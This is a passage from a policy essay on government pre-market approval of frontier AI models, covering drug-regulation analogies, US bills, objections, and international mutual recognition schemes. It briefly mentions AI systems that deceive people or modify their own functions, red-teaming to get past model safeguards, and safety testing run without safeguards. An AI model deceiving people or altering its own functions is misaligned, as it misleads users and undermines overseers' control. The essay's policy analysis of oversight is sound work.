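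Most importantly for AI, both groups of devices in the study went through some check before sale. The study therefore supports the claim that a demanding check goes with fewer safety problems than a lenient one, but it does not show how either compares with no check. It also found that approval did not guarantee public evidence, since the main trial results were published for only 37 of the 75 devices that the researchers classed as major innovations.

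### Which stage to control

Proposals for AI differ mainly in when the developer must stop and wait for approval. An authority can require approval before the developer trains a model, uses the finished model internally, or releases it.

The proposals closest to drug regulation focus on release. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to prove to a regulator that the models are safe before they reach the market. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (Lenhart and Myers West, 2024), published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, draws lessons from the FDA's history more than it designs a new agency. It treats control over market entry as the main source of the FDA's power. Mark and Scher cite it in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) when they argue that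 the FDA is also a model for controlling development, because a drug's maker deals with the regulator at several stages before the final review.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring approval for only the largest AI projects, once before large-scale training and again before deployment. The regulator would also examine the project between the two approvals and monitor the model after release. Salvador acknowledges difficulties, including developers who deploy without permission and the lack of an agreed standard for when a model is ready.

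Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building a similar system in steps. Companies would start by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. In time, regulators could require approval before a run starts, as they already do before some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. Audits of data centres would help detect secret training runs. Regulators could then also decide whether to allow a model's release, and could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training first. A company that refused to take part would lose access to the advanced chips it needs.

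Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can carry out such training runs, they do so once or twice a year, and they already spend months planning and assess the risks beforehand. The plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that it becomes much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, weaken the link between computing power and capability. An authority that uses a computation threshold could then miss dangerous models trained below that threshold.

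Mark and Scher discuss approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its parameters or gives users remote access. They argue that governments usually act after a disaster, which may be too late for AI that people cannot control. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon.

Mark and Scher also examine whether American courts would accept such a system. Congress would have to pass a law, because courts expect it to clearly authorise an agency to act on a question of this importance. Developers would probably argue that the system violates their constitutional right to free speech. Mark and Scher think that right covers algorithms but probably not a model's parameters, and that courts would allow approval if the procedure had enough safeguards for applicants. They see slow agency rulemaking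 as the larger obstacle. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, so this is a sympathetic reading of the law. Still, a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would give developers more protection than they have under current American practice.

### Bills in Congress

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with an approval system. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No test result would allow a developer to release either kind.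 In the decision rule, the sponsors set L so high that they do not expect anyone to show that p is low enough.

The bill would immediately pause development of other advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Belfield's figures, so the pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. Afterwards, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill would therefore license companies and approve each model.

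The department would have to interpret some difficult terms. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these only as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

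In their early summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the penalty of up to 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar told reporters that letting companies follow voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the government seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent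 AI*, reported that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations and notes that publishing an open-source model would count as deployment. The bill makes release conditional on compliance with the testing programme rather than on a good result, so in Carpenter and Ezell's terms it has mandatory testing but lacks a full veto. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

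Under *The Frontier Act*, a bill from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed independent verifiers would assess whether the largest developers' safety policies and risk monitoring were adequate. This is even further from approving individual models, and is more like auditing a carmaker's factory than approving a car.

Internal use gets less attention than training or release. Salvador, Belfield and the Sanders–Casar bill would all require an authority's approval before training and again before deployment. Between the two approvals, a developer could use a finished model in its own research for months. Sanders and Casar want the new department to monitor systems throughout this period, and Belfield wants stricter security against theft. A country that controls only release on its own territory would have no say over this internal use, and if the developer is foreign, the country's authority might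 not even know that the model exists.

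## The case against pre-market approval

Some critics of pre-market approval reject any rule that lets a government stop the release of an AI model. Others could accept such a rule if a statute set published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The two groups have often sounded alike since the American events of June 2026, but a better-designed approval system could satisfy only the second.

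### Delay and the drug lag

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a useful one. The second error is harder to notice because nobody can name the patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved. In 1962, Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, and in the 1970s economists and doctors began measuring this second error.

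*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article openly hostile to regulatory delay, recounts the two classic studies. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the 1962 law had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and had left consumers worse off on balance. A year later Wardell documented a "drug lag", in which new drugs reached Americans later than patients in other developed countries. The article also makes the good point that standards of proof should be looser for deadly diseases, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. It cites an analysis of pancreatic cancer in which regulators should tolerate a chance of roughly 24 to 28 per cent that an ineffective drug passes its trial, compared with the usual limit of 2.5 per cent.

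*Drug Lag and Associated Factors for Approved Drugs in Korea* (Cho and Han, 2022) defines drug lag as the time between a drug's first approval anywhere and its approval in a given country. The United States no longer trails Europe by this measure. For drugs that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* puts the average European delay between 2013 and 2023 at little more than a month. That figure is rough because it comes from subtracting calendar years, and it hides large differences between drugs. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that US approval came first by a median of 363 days. The FDA's reviews were shorter by a median of about 270 days, so the EMA's slower review probably explains much of that gap.

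A drug may never reach smaller markets. *Availability and Affordability of Drugs With a Conditional Approval* followed 13 medicines that the EMA had approved conditionally. The United States had approved nine of them, Korea six, and Taiwan and New Zealand two each. Some makers may never have applied, because a separate application is not always profitable in a small market. This is a more worrying precedent for national approval of AI models than a delay of some months. But none of these lag figures shows whether patients gained or lost overall, since a late approval sometimes spares them a bad drug.

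Critics of pre-market approval for AI argue that the same delay does more damage to a product with a short life. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro notes that developers often produce new models within months, while American safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. If a model had six months before its successor replaced it, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of that time. A review of 301 days, the FDA's median for new drugs according to *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States*, would take longer than the full six months.

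Still, a month's delay to an AI model usually harms users less than a month's delay to a drug harms patients. Users keep the previous model and lose only the improvement, whereas a patient may have no other treatment. Officials can also shorten the delay by testing while the developer finishes its own checks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government uses a defined legal power to stop it. This would protect developers from slow officials, but an understaffed authority would let models through unexamined.

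Delay is a strong objection to reviews that take as long as drug reviews, but a fairly weak one to a single review of a few weeks. It becomes strong again if many countries review the same model one after another. Ten consecutive 30-day reviews would take 300 days, even if every authority met its deadline.

### Political misuse

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who had welcomed the June order, was much more critical by July. He argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that an agency with power over releases would probably punish companies the government dislikes, and that the temptation is greater when the product can generate political speech. This objection applies to any approval power, however Congress designs it. But Londoño also thinks the present informal practice may be worse than an "FDA for AI". An agency acting under a statute would have to decide on technical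 grounds, publish its reasons and face appeals. He ends by asking Congress for a statute limited to significant risks.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to a government doing this without a statute, published criteria or appeal. It suggests that, under secret rules, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical and the centre firmly opposes President Trump, but the public would have no reliable way to find out if such things happened. The centre wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with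 mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

De Mooy, who thinks pre-release security review is reasonable in principle, proposes a more detailed design. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review but keep the tests classified. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with published limits on key length. Each review would end in one of a few listed outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. The government would also publish its criteria for choosing which organisations get early access. Roughly 100 organisations had it in August.

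These rules would make abuse harder but not impossible. An official can always ask for one more test, and a court may take so long to rule that the model is no longer competitive. A government could also refuse a foreign model to protect a domestic developer and cite safety as the reason.

Yet governments can punish developers without an approval law, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk. An approval law could leave developers safer than they are now if it also restricted those powers, but would make their position worse if it only added a veto. Londoño returned to this problem in October in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), which calls for clear limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies.

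### Whether approval would make models safer

Castro gives two reasons to doubt that approval would improve safety. Attackers could download models that foreign developers publish, so restricting American companies would not keep the capability from them. And attackers already succeed because hospitals, utilities and companies run insecure and outdated software, which approval would not fix.

Both points are true, but a review that delays the easiest route to a dangerous capability can still give defenders time to fix the worst flaws if the foreign alternatives are weaker or arrive later. Castro offers no evidence that checks before release fail to reduce harm, and the medical-device study is weak evidence that they do reduce it.

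Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that anyone could certify a model as safe. He argues that a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, while a language model meets an almost endless range of inputs. He adds that if developers cannot stop their own models from inventing facts, a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". This is a strong argument against a general certificate of safety, but a weaker one against a narrow certificate, which might list only the kinds of cyberattack testers attempted with the model and the results.

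Lyons also argues that developers have good reasons to police themselves, and points out that Anthropic held Mythos back without a government order. But that example shows restraint by only one developer with one model, and the case for approval rests on developers that would not hold back.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in a Politico article reprinted by the advocacy group Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Approval at release does not address these risks, and it lengthens the time in which only the company has access to its best model. The proposals that also cover internal use would meet this objection, at least for domestic developers.

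### Whether model weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. If releasing a model is speech, requiring approval first looks a lot like a prior restraint. The amendment does not bind other governments, so this objection applies only to approval required by the United States.

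*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases its claim on two doctrines. The first is Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source. The second is companies' right to editorial control, which Barthold takes to include their choice of training data, training goals and guardrails. An essay in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", though it concedes the point is contestable.

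Approval would mainly control the release of weights, which are harder to defend as speech than outputs. The leading precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program whose author needed an arms-export licence to publish it. Mark and Scher explain that the courts protected its source code, which people read and discuss, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. They think weights are more like object code. Rozenshtein (2024) draws the same distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

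Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no person writes a model's weights and almost nobody can interpret them. Salib also doubts that outputs are human expression, since a chatbot can describe a beetle's mating habits even when the chatbot's makers know nothing about them. He would give outputs the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers.

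The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether model weights or outputs are speech. The argument that weights are not speech seems stronger, but it does not justify every condition a government might attach to their release. Even according to the Lawfare essay that defends safety laws, courts should strike down a ban on AI models criticizing the government.

The legal standard therefore depends on what the authority tests. A rule that restricts speech without regard to its content must be substantially related to an important public interest. A rule that targets particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder for the government to prove. Mark and Scher expect an approval scheme to involve both kinds of rule, because a test of whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon has to judge the content of its answers. They think such a test could survive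 a legal challenge if it were narrow. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

Mark and Scher list four safeguards the scheme would need if it restricts protected speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building such protections into any licensing regime, whether or not weights are speech. Current American practice lacks clear standards; the Foundation for American Innovation's essay doubted that even the administration knew what would satisfy it.

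A well-drafted statute could supply clear standards, deadlines and appeals. The burden of proof is a harder problem, because supporters of drug-style approval want the developer to prove that its model is safe. If the government had to justify a refusal instead, an authority with inconclusive test results would have to approve the model. Mark and Scher note that a rule could avoid this problem by ignoring content and governing only the time, place and manner of speech, because such a rule does not need the four safeguards.

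### Fixed costs and large developers

An application costs a small developer about as much as a large one if their models raise the same questions. If it cost 5 million dollars, that would be 0.05 per cent of annual sales for a developer that sells 10 billion dollars a year, and 50 per cent for one that sells 10 million. Lyons notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons does not question Altman's sincerity, but expects licensing to leave fewer competitors with more similar products.

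Waiving the application fee would help only a little, since a firm would still have to pay for its experiments. A start-up with nothing else to sell also loses more by waiting than a firm with other products. Publicly funded testing would probably help the start-up more than a fee waiver.

Thresholds based on training compute work better. De Mooy notes that one current bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, as California's earlier bill SB 1047 did. A company that can pay for such a training run can probably pay for an application too. But De Mooy warns that developers can plan their training to stay below the threshold, and that cheap further training can give a model new abilities without crossing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead regulate large developers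 as organisations. This would also spare small firms, including any that build something dangerous.

Rules, like companies, can become entrenched. Dean Ball, who co-wrote that proposal, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic". A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, is a reasonable answer.

Even with a threshold, a developer that needs approval would have to apply separately in each country. If 30 countries each charged the hypothetical 5 million dollars, it would need 150 million to sell in all of them. The largest companies could pay that, but a smaller one would choose a few big markets, as drug makers seem to. This objection applies to separate national approvals, and a single approval that other countries accepted would avoid it.

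### What opponents would use instead

Few opponents want governments to do nothing, but the alternatives they propose often look better for the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, than for a country whose people use a foreign model.

Lyons favours liability. Lawsuits would make developers pay for harm and would gradually show which designs cause it. But victims have to win first. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, the industry opposes new AI laws on the ground that general law is enough, then argues in court that general law does not cover AI. A foreign victim must also find a court with jurisdiction over the developer, and may have to enforce the judgment where the developer keeps its assets. Liability can work against a company with local offices and paying customers, but it offers little against a developer that published its model's weights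 abroad and has no local presence, or after a disaster that costs more than the company owns.

Disclosure works across borders more easily than approval does. Once a developer publishes its test results to satisfy one government, every other government can read them. But a government can also keep test results secret. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

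Castro prefers testing by agreement, with more money for CAISI. Toner likewise suggests that giving officials early access as advisers could be better than giving them a veto. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting and replies that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. More money could fix that, but another country also needs the developer's consent to test its model. Castro himself reports that European officials have complained of being left out of some tests. A small state can offer a developer much less than the EU can, and has less to threaten it with.

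Incident reporting requires developers to tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required this for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In the EU, they must report "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The early record of incident reporting is discouraging. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The company also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly to blame. Even a prompt report of the Australian breach would have gone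 to Brussels, and Australia would have depended on the EU to pass it on.

Societal resilience, here the ability to withstand an attack that uses AI, depends least on where the developer is. A country can repair the software in its hospitals and power grid without asking anyone abroad, and the repairs help against every model, including those that no authority has examined. Castro considers this the proper response to models like Mythos. However, building resilience is slow and expensive, and it does much more against cyberattacks than against bad medical advice. It also works best when defenders can use a new model before attackers do. Anthropic gave a group that included Amazon and Google early access to Mythos, but a foreign hospital had no right to join.

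## The case for approving once and recognising everywhere

A single approval that every country accepted would spare developers the cost and delay of applying in each one. The savings would depend on the national approval requirements it replaced.

### One model in thirty markets

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model in 30 countries, and each country's authority needs five assessors for 30 days, or 150 assessor-days, to review it. Suppose also that all the authorities run the same tests, meet their deadlines and approve the model.

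| Arrangement | First country gets the model | Last country gets it | Assessor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 reviews, one after another | Day 30 | Day 900 | 4,500 |
| 30 reviews at the same time | Day 30 | Day 30 | 4,500 |
| One review that all countries accept | Day 30 | Day 30 | 150 |
| One review, then a short check in each of the other 29 countries | Day 30 | Day 35 | 440 |

When countries review a model one after another, the last one waits about two and a half years. If the developer replaced the model six months after submitting it, only the first five countries would have had a chance to use it.

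Simultaneous reviews remove that delay but need 150 qualified assessors at once. If the world had only 50, they could form ten teams, and the reviews would take three rounds, or 90 days.

Recognition saves about 97 per cent of the labour in this example. With enough assessors, simultaneous reviews are as fast as a single one, so countries could avoid the delay just by agreeing on a common submission date. Regulatory reliance, shown in the last row of the table, keeps most of the labour saving. That row assumes that each of the other authorities has two people spend five days reading the first authority's report before it makes its own decision.

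The table leaves out the risk of error. Suppose a review has a one in five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If one authority reviews the model for everyone, the flaw has a 20 per cent chance of reaching all 30 countries. If three authorities review it independently and warn one another, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, and the reviews take 450 assessor-days. The real figure would be higher than 0.8 per cent, because authorities that use similar tests tend to miss the same things. Even so, two or three reviews seem to balance risk and effort better than either one or thirty.

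What the other countries agree to accept also matters. In the earlier example, country Y refused a model that country X had approved on the same evidence, because Y had more to lose. Y could still refuse if it had agreed to accept only X's test results, but not if it had agreed to accept X's approval.

### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would mainly examine governments, an approach it calls jurisdictional certification.

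States would first create an International AI Organization, which would write minimum standards with national regulators. Each state would put the standards into its own law and apply them to developers on its territory. In one version, the state would license developers, each model they trained with more than a set amount of computation, and operators of large data centres. Those operators could not supply computing power to unlicensed developers.

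The organisation would then audit each state and certify it if its laws contained the standards and its regulator could enforce them. Participating states would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. American aviation officials similarly check whether a foreign country's aviation authority meets international standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it does not.

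International agreements are often hard to enforce because each state would prefer that another punish violators. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions on trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with those countries would then risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left. Trager and colleagues think world trade law would permit the restrictions, provided they protect safety or security and are not a disguised way to favour domestic companies.

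Trager and colleagues offer evidence that is suggestive at best that such schemes work. They note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft also improved enormously, so the figures do not show how much the oversight contributed. The Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' controls on money laundering, is a closer precedent. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This suggests that outside pressure can get states to adopt common rules, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined.

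Certification would keep out AI from uncertified states, but it would not automatically produce a single approval, either. A certified state could still review a model that another certified state had approved, and the proposal lets groups of countries add their own requirements. In the 30-market example, certification would save 29 reviews only if the states also agreed to accept one another's approvals.

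An import ban is also much harder to apply to software than to aircraft, and an inspector cannot tell from looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that export controls will have to develop further. Belfield proposes barring countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. That would be easier to enforce, since many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies worldwide. But it would put little pressure on a country whose residents use models that run on computers abroad.

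Most of what jurisdictional certification needs does not exist yet. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI states would probably adopt licensing, or something close to it, in the coming years, and that an international body could then align their systems. Of the four governments compared earlier, only China has adopted either. States would still have to create the international body, agree on the minimum standards and pass the trade laws.

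### Private regulators with licences in several countries

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that countries will agree on detailed rules for AI, and look for a way to reduce repeated work without such an agreement. Clark works at Anthropic, which their proposed scheme would regulate.

Under their proposal, governments would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private organisations to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, which would set technical requirements, test the product and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators and could revoke their licences. In theory, the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because each would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence.

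A private regulator could hold licences in many countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Canada licenses all seven, but Japan does not trust the juries and the United Arab Emirates does not trust the audits. A company that hires a regulator that uses statistical tests can sell in all three countries. A company that prefers the juries must stay out of Japan or hire a second regulator. This arrangement would suit X and Y well because each country still sets its own targets. One regulator could estimate the risk for both, and each country could apply its own threshold.

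The scheme looks weaker for frontier models. Hadfield and Clark describe private regulators that would test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Government experts would license the regulators whose methods justify "high confidence" that the model gives terrorists no such help. A government can drop a self-driving car regulator if its clients' cars crash too often, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to learn which regulator was careless. Its experts would have to judge the testing methods themselves, which would require much of the skill that governments were supposed to get from the private sector. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to hire more technical experts.

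Regulators may also have too few clients. Hadfield and Clark warn that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI. Belfield estimates that five to ten companies matter for frontier AI, which would hardly support seven independent regulators. Regulators with so few clients might also be tempted to treat them leniently.

To set up the scheme, legislators would have to require developers to hire a regulator, and governments would need licensing offices that could tell a good regulator from a bad one. The regulators are the part closest to existing, because non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models for developers. These groups would still have to grow considerably and acquire legal powers.

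### What the EU AI Act already permits

The EU's AI Act already allows a limited form of recognition. Under *Article 39* (European Commission), an assessment body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same requirements as European ones or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. In *Recital 127* (European Commission), legislators asked the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose. Under such an agreement, a Canadian laboratory, for example, could certify an AI system for sale in the EU, but only against the EU's own rules.

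The EU does not appear to have concluded any such agreement by late 2026. The closest publicly announced step came in December 2025, when Canada and the EU said in their *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (Government of Canada, 2025) that they envisaged "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of assessments for AI-enabled and cybersecurity products, in line with the procedure in the AI Act.

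Existing agreements do not fill the gap. According to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence an update*, Switzerland's long-standing mutual recognition agreement with the EU does not cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which Swiss manufacturers will have to meet separately. The EU and the United States committed in August 2025 to negotiate an agreement on cybersecurity. Ten months later, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still urging them, in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), to turn that commitment into a first set of measures.

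Foreign bodies also have little to do until the assessments begin. Member states have themselves been slow to set up their assessment arrangements, according to a Council of the European Union text on the 2026 amendments.

Even a signed agreement would not cover general-purpose models. It would allow foreign bodies to do only what notified bodies do, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A foreign body would therefore have no certificate to issue for a general-purpose model. If a company builds such a model into a medical device, a notified body may examine the model as part of the device, but the certificate will cover the device. To use Article 39 for frontier models, the EU would first have to change the law to require third-party assessment of them.

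### Agreeing on a standard

An authority can confidently accept another's approval only if it knows what the approval means, but countries do not yet agree even on which models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty regulate the same broad subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the class of models they cover, and fifteen rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical threshold.

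Trager and colleagues reply that states need to agree only on minimum standards for shared threats to public safety, and can keep their own rules on matters such as privacy. This is reasonable, since governments probably differ less about biological weapons than about political speech. But under their proposal, certification cannot start until there is enough international agreement on those standards.

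Hadfield and Clark reply that countries need not agree, because each can set its own goals and license whichever regulators meet them. That protects national choice but reduces the saving. Suppose half the work in each 150-day review is the same everywhere, and the other half covers one country's own requirements. A shared regulator would spend 75 assessor-days on the common work once and 75 more on each of the 30 countries, or 2,325 in all. That is about half the 4,500 needed for 30 separate reviews, but far more than the 150 needed for a single review accepted everywhere.

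### Distrust between the United States and China

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other decide which models are safe. Trager and colleagues recognise that the leading powers share fewer interests in AI than they did in aviation or nuclear energy. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Alternatively, a group of friendly states could start without the rest. They could begin sooner and share information more freely, but other states would have less reason to respect their standards.

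A club that included the United States could probably put real pressure on outsiders. Without the United States, its members would have to threaten to give up many of the best models, and outsiders might not believe them.

Hadfield and Clark argue that their approach avoids the problem because the US and Chinese governments could each license only the regulators they trusted. This would work if they disagreed only about rules, but it does not help much if each suspects that any organisation with access to its developers' models will pass what it learns to the other side. The two countries would then probably license entirely different regulators, and a developer would need at least two reviews to sell in both, which would still be much better than thirty.

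### Secrets in the test file

A thorough test file for a frontier model might explain how testers got past its safeguards, how much it could help someone attack a power grid, and how the developer trained it. Another authority needs some of this information to judge the approval, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Trager and colleagues designed their scheme partly to address this. The home regulator would keep the file, and the international organisation would examine the regulator. Some tests, such as those for bias, would reveal little that is dangerous and could be shared freely. For more sensitive matters, they cite how the IAEA handled national intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency let only a few staff see the material, had them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. A state could also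 recommend a standard without explaining its technical reasons. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to ease the problem but not solve it.

Keeping the file at home protects secrets, but it also prevents other countries from checking the decision. The American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified, so an international auditor might be able to confirm that officials had run the test but not whether the test was any good. The other 29 countries would then be relying on the American authority's reputation, without evidence about the particular model. Private regulators would not remove this difficulty, because one licensed in 30 countries might hold files on several developers' models, which would make it an unusually valuable target for spies.

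## Whether an AI model can be defined and tested well enough to approve

A drug regulator can identify exactly which molecule it approved, and it knows from decades of research which kinds of harm to look for. Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that frontier AI might not yet meet the conditions that make drug approval possible, but thought that better tests and experience with lighter rules could change this. Drug approval also developed slowly. The American law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them before they went on sale. Since 2024, outside evaluators have gained much better access to AI developers, while the tests themselves have improved less.

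### The product and the companies behind it

Approval works best if the product is the same for every user. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a regulator can combine their experiences and learn how often it damages the liver. A fixed version of an AI model seems to meet this condition even better, since every copy has identical parameters. But what a model can do also depends on its permissions, the tools connected to it and the filters around it.

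In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. The results therefore do not show how a model would behave with those safeguards. An authority could deal with this by approving a particular version of a model with listed filters and tools. That would make the product identifiable, but the certificate would no longer cover the model once a customer connected it to a new tool.

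Carpenter and Ezell's second condition is that the regulator knows which firms to watch. Drug trials are so expensive, and patents so valuable, that few companies develop a drug unnoticed. In 2024 the main developers of AI models were also well known, though it was possible that cheaper training would add many more. So far this has not become a serious problem at the frontier. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally.

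Carpenter and Ezell also observed that regulated companies usually have departments that deal with the regulator and produce the records it needs. In 2024, frontier developers had only begun to build such departments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to 186 pages and covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, which suggests that at least one developer has gone much further. Companies that modify downloadable models are much harder to regulate because they may have no such staff and often know little about how the original developer trained the model.

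### Tests that measure known harms

Regulators know where to look for most of the ways a drug can go wrong, although in principle those ways are endless. Liver damage, for example, has an agreed definition and established measurements, and a trial can enrol enough patients to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody can run a trial to count how often an AI model causes a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish harms that experts can list but cannot assign a probability to from harms that nobody has imagined yet. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis missed the second kind, because they included no scenario with a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, can also miss harms that the testers have not imagined.

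This is a problem for the approval threshold described earlier, because an authority can apply it only if it can estimate p, the probability of serious harm. Testers can measure whether a model completes a hacking task. To estimate p, they also have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, whether its safeguards would stop them and how well victims could defend themselves.

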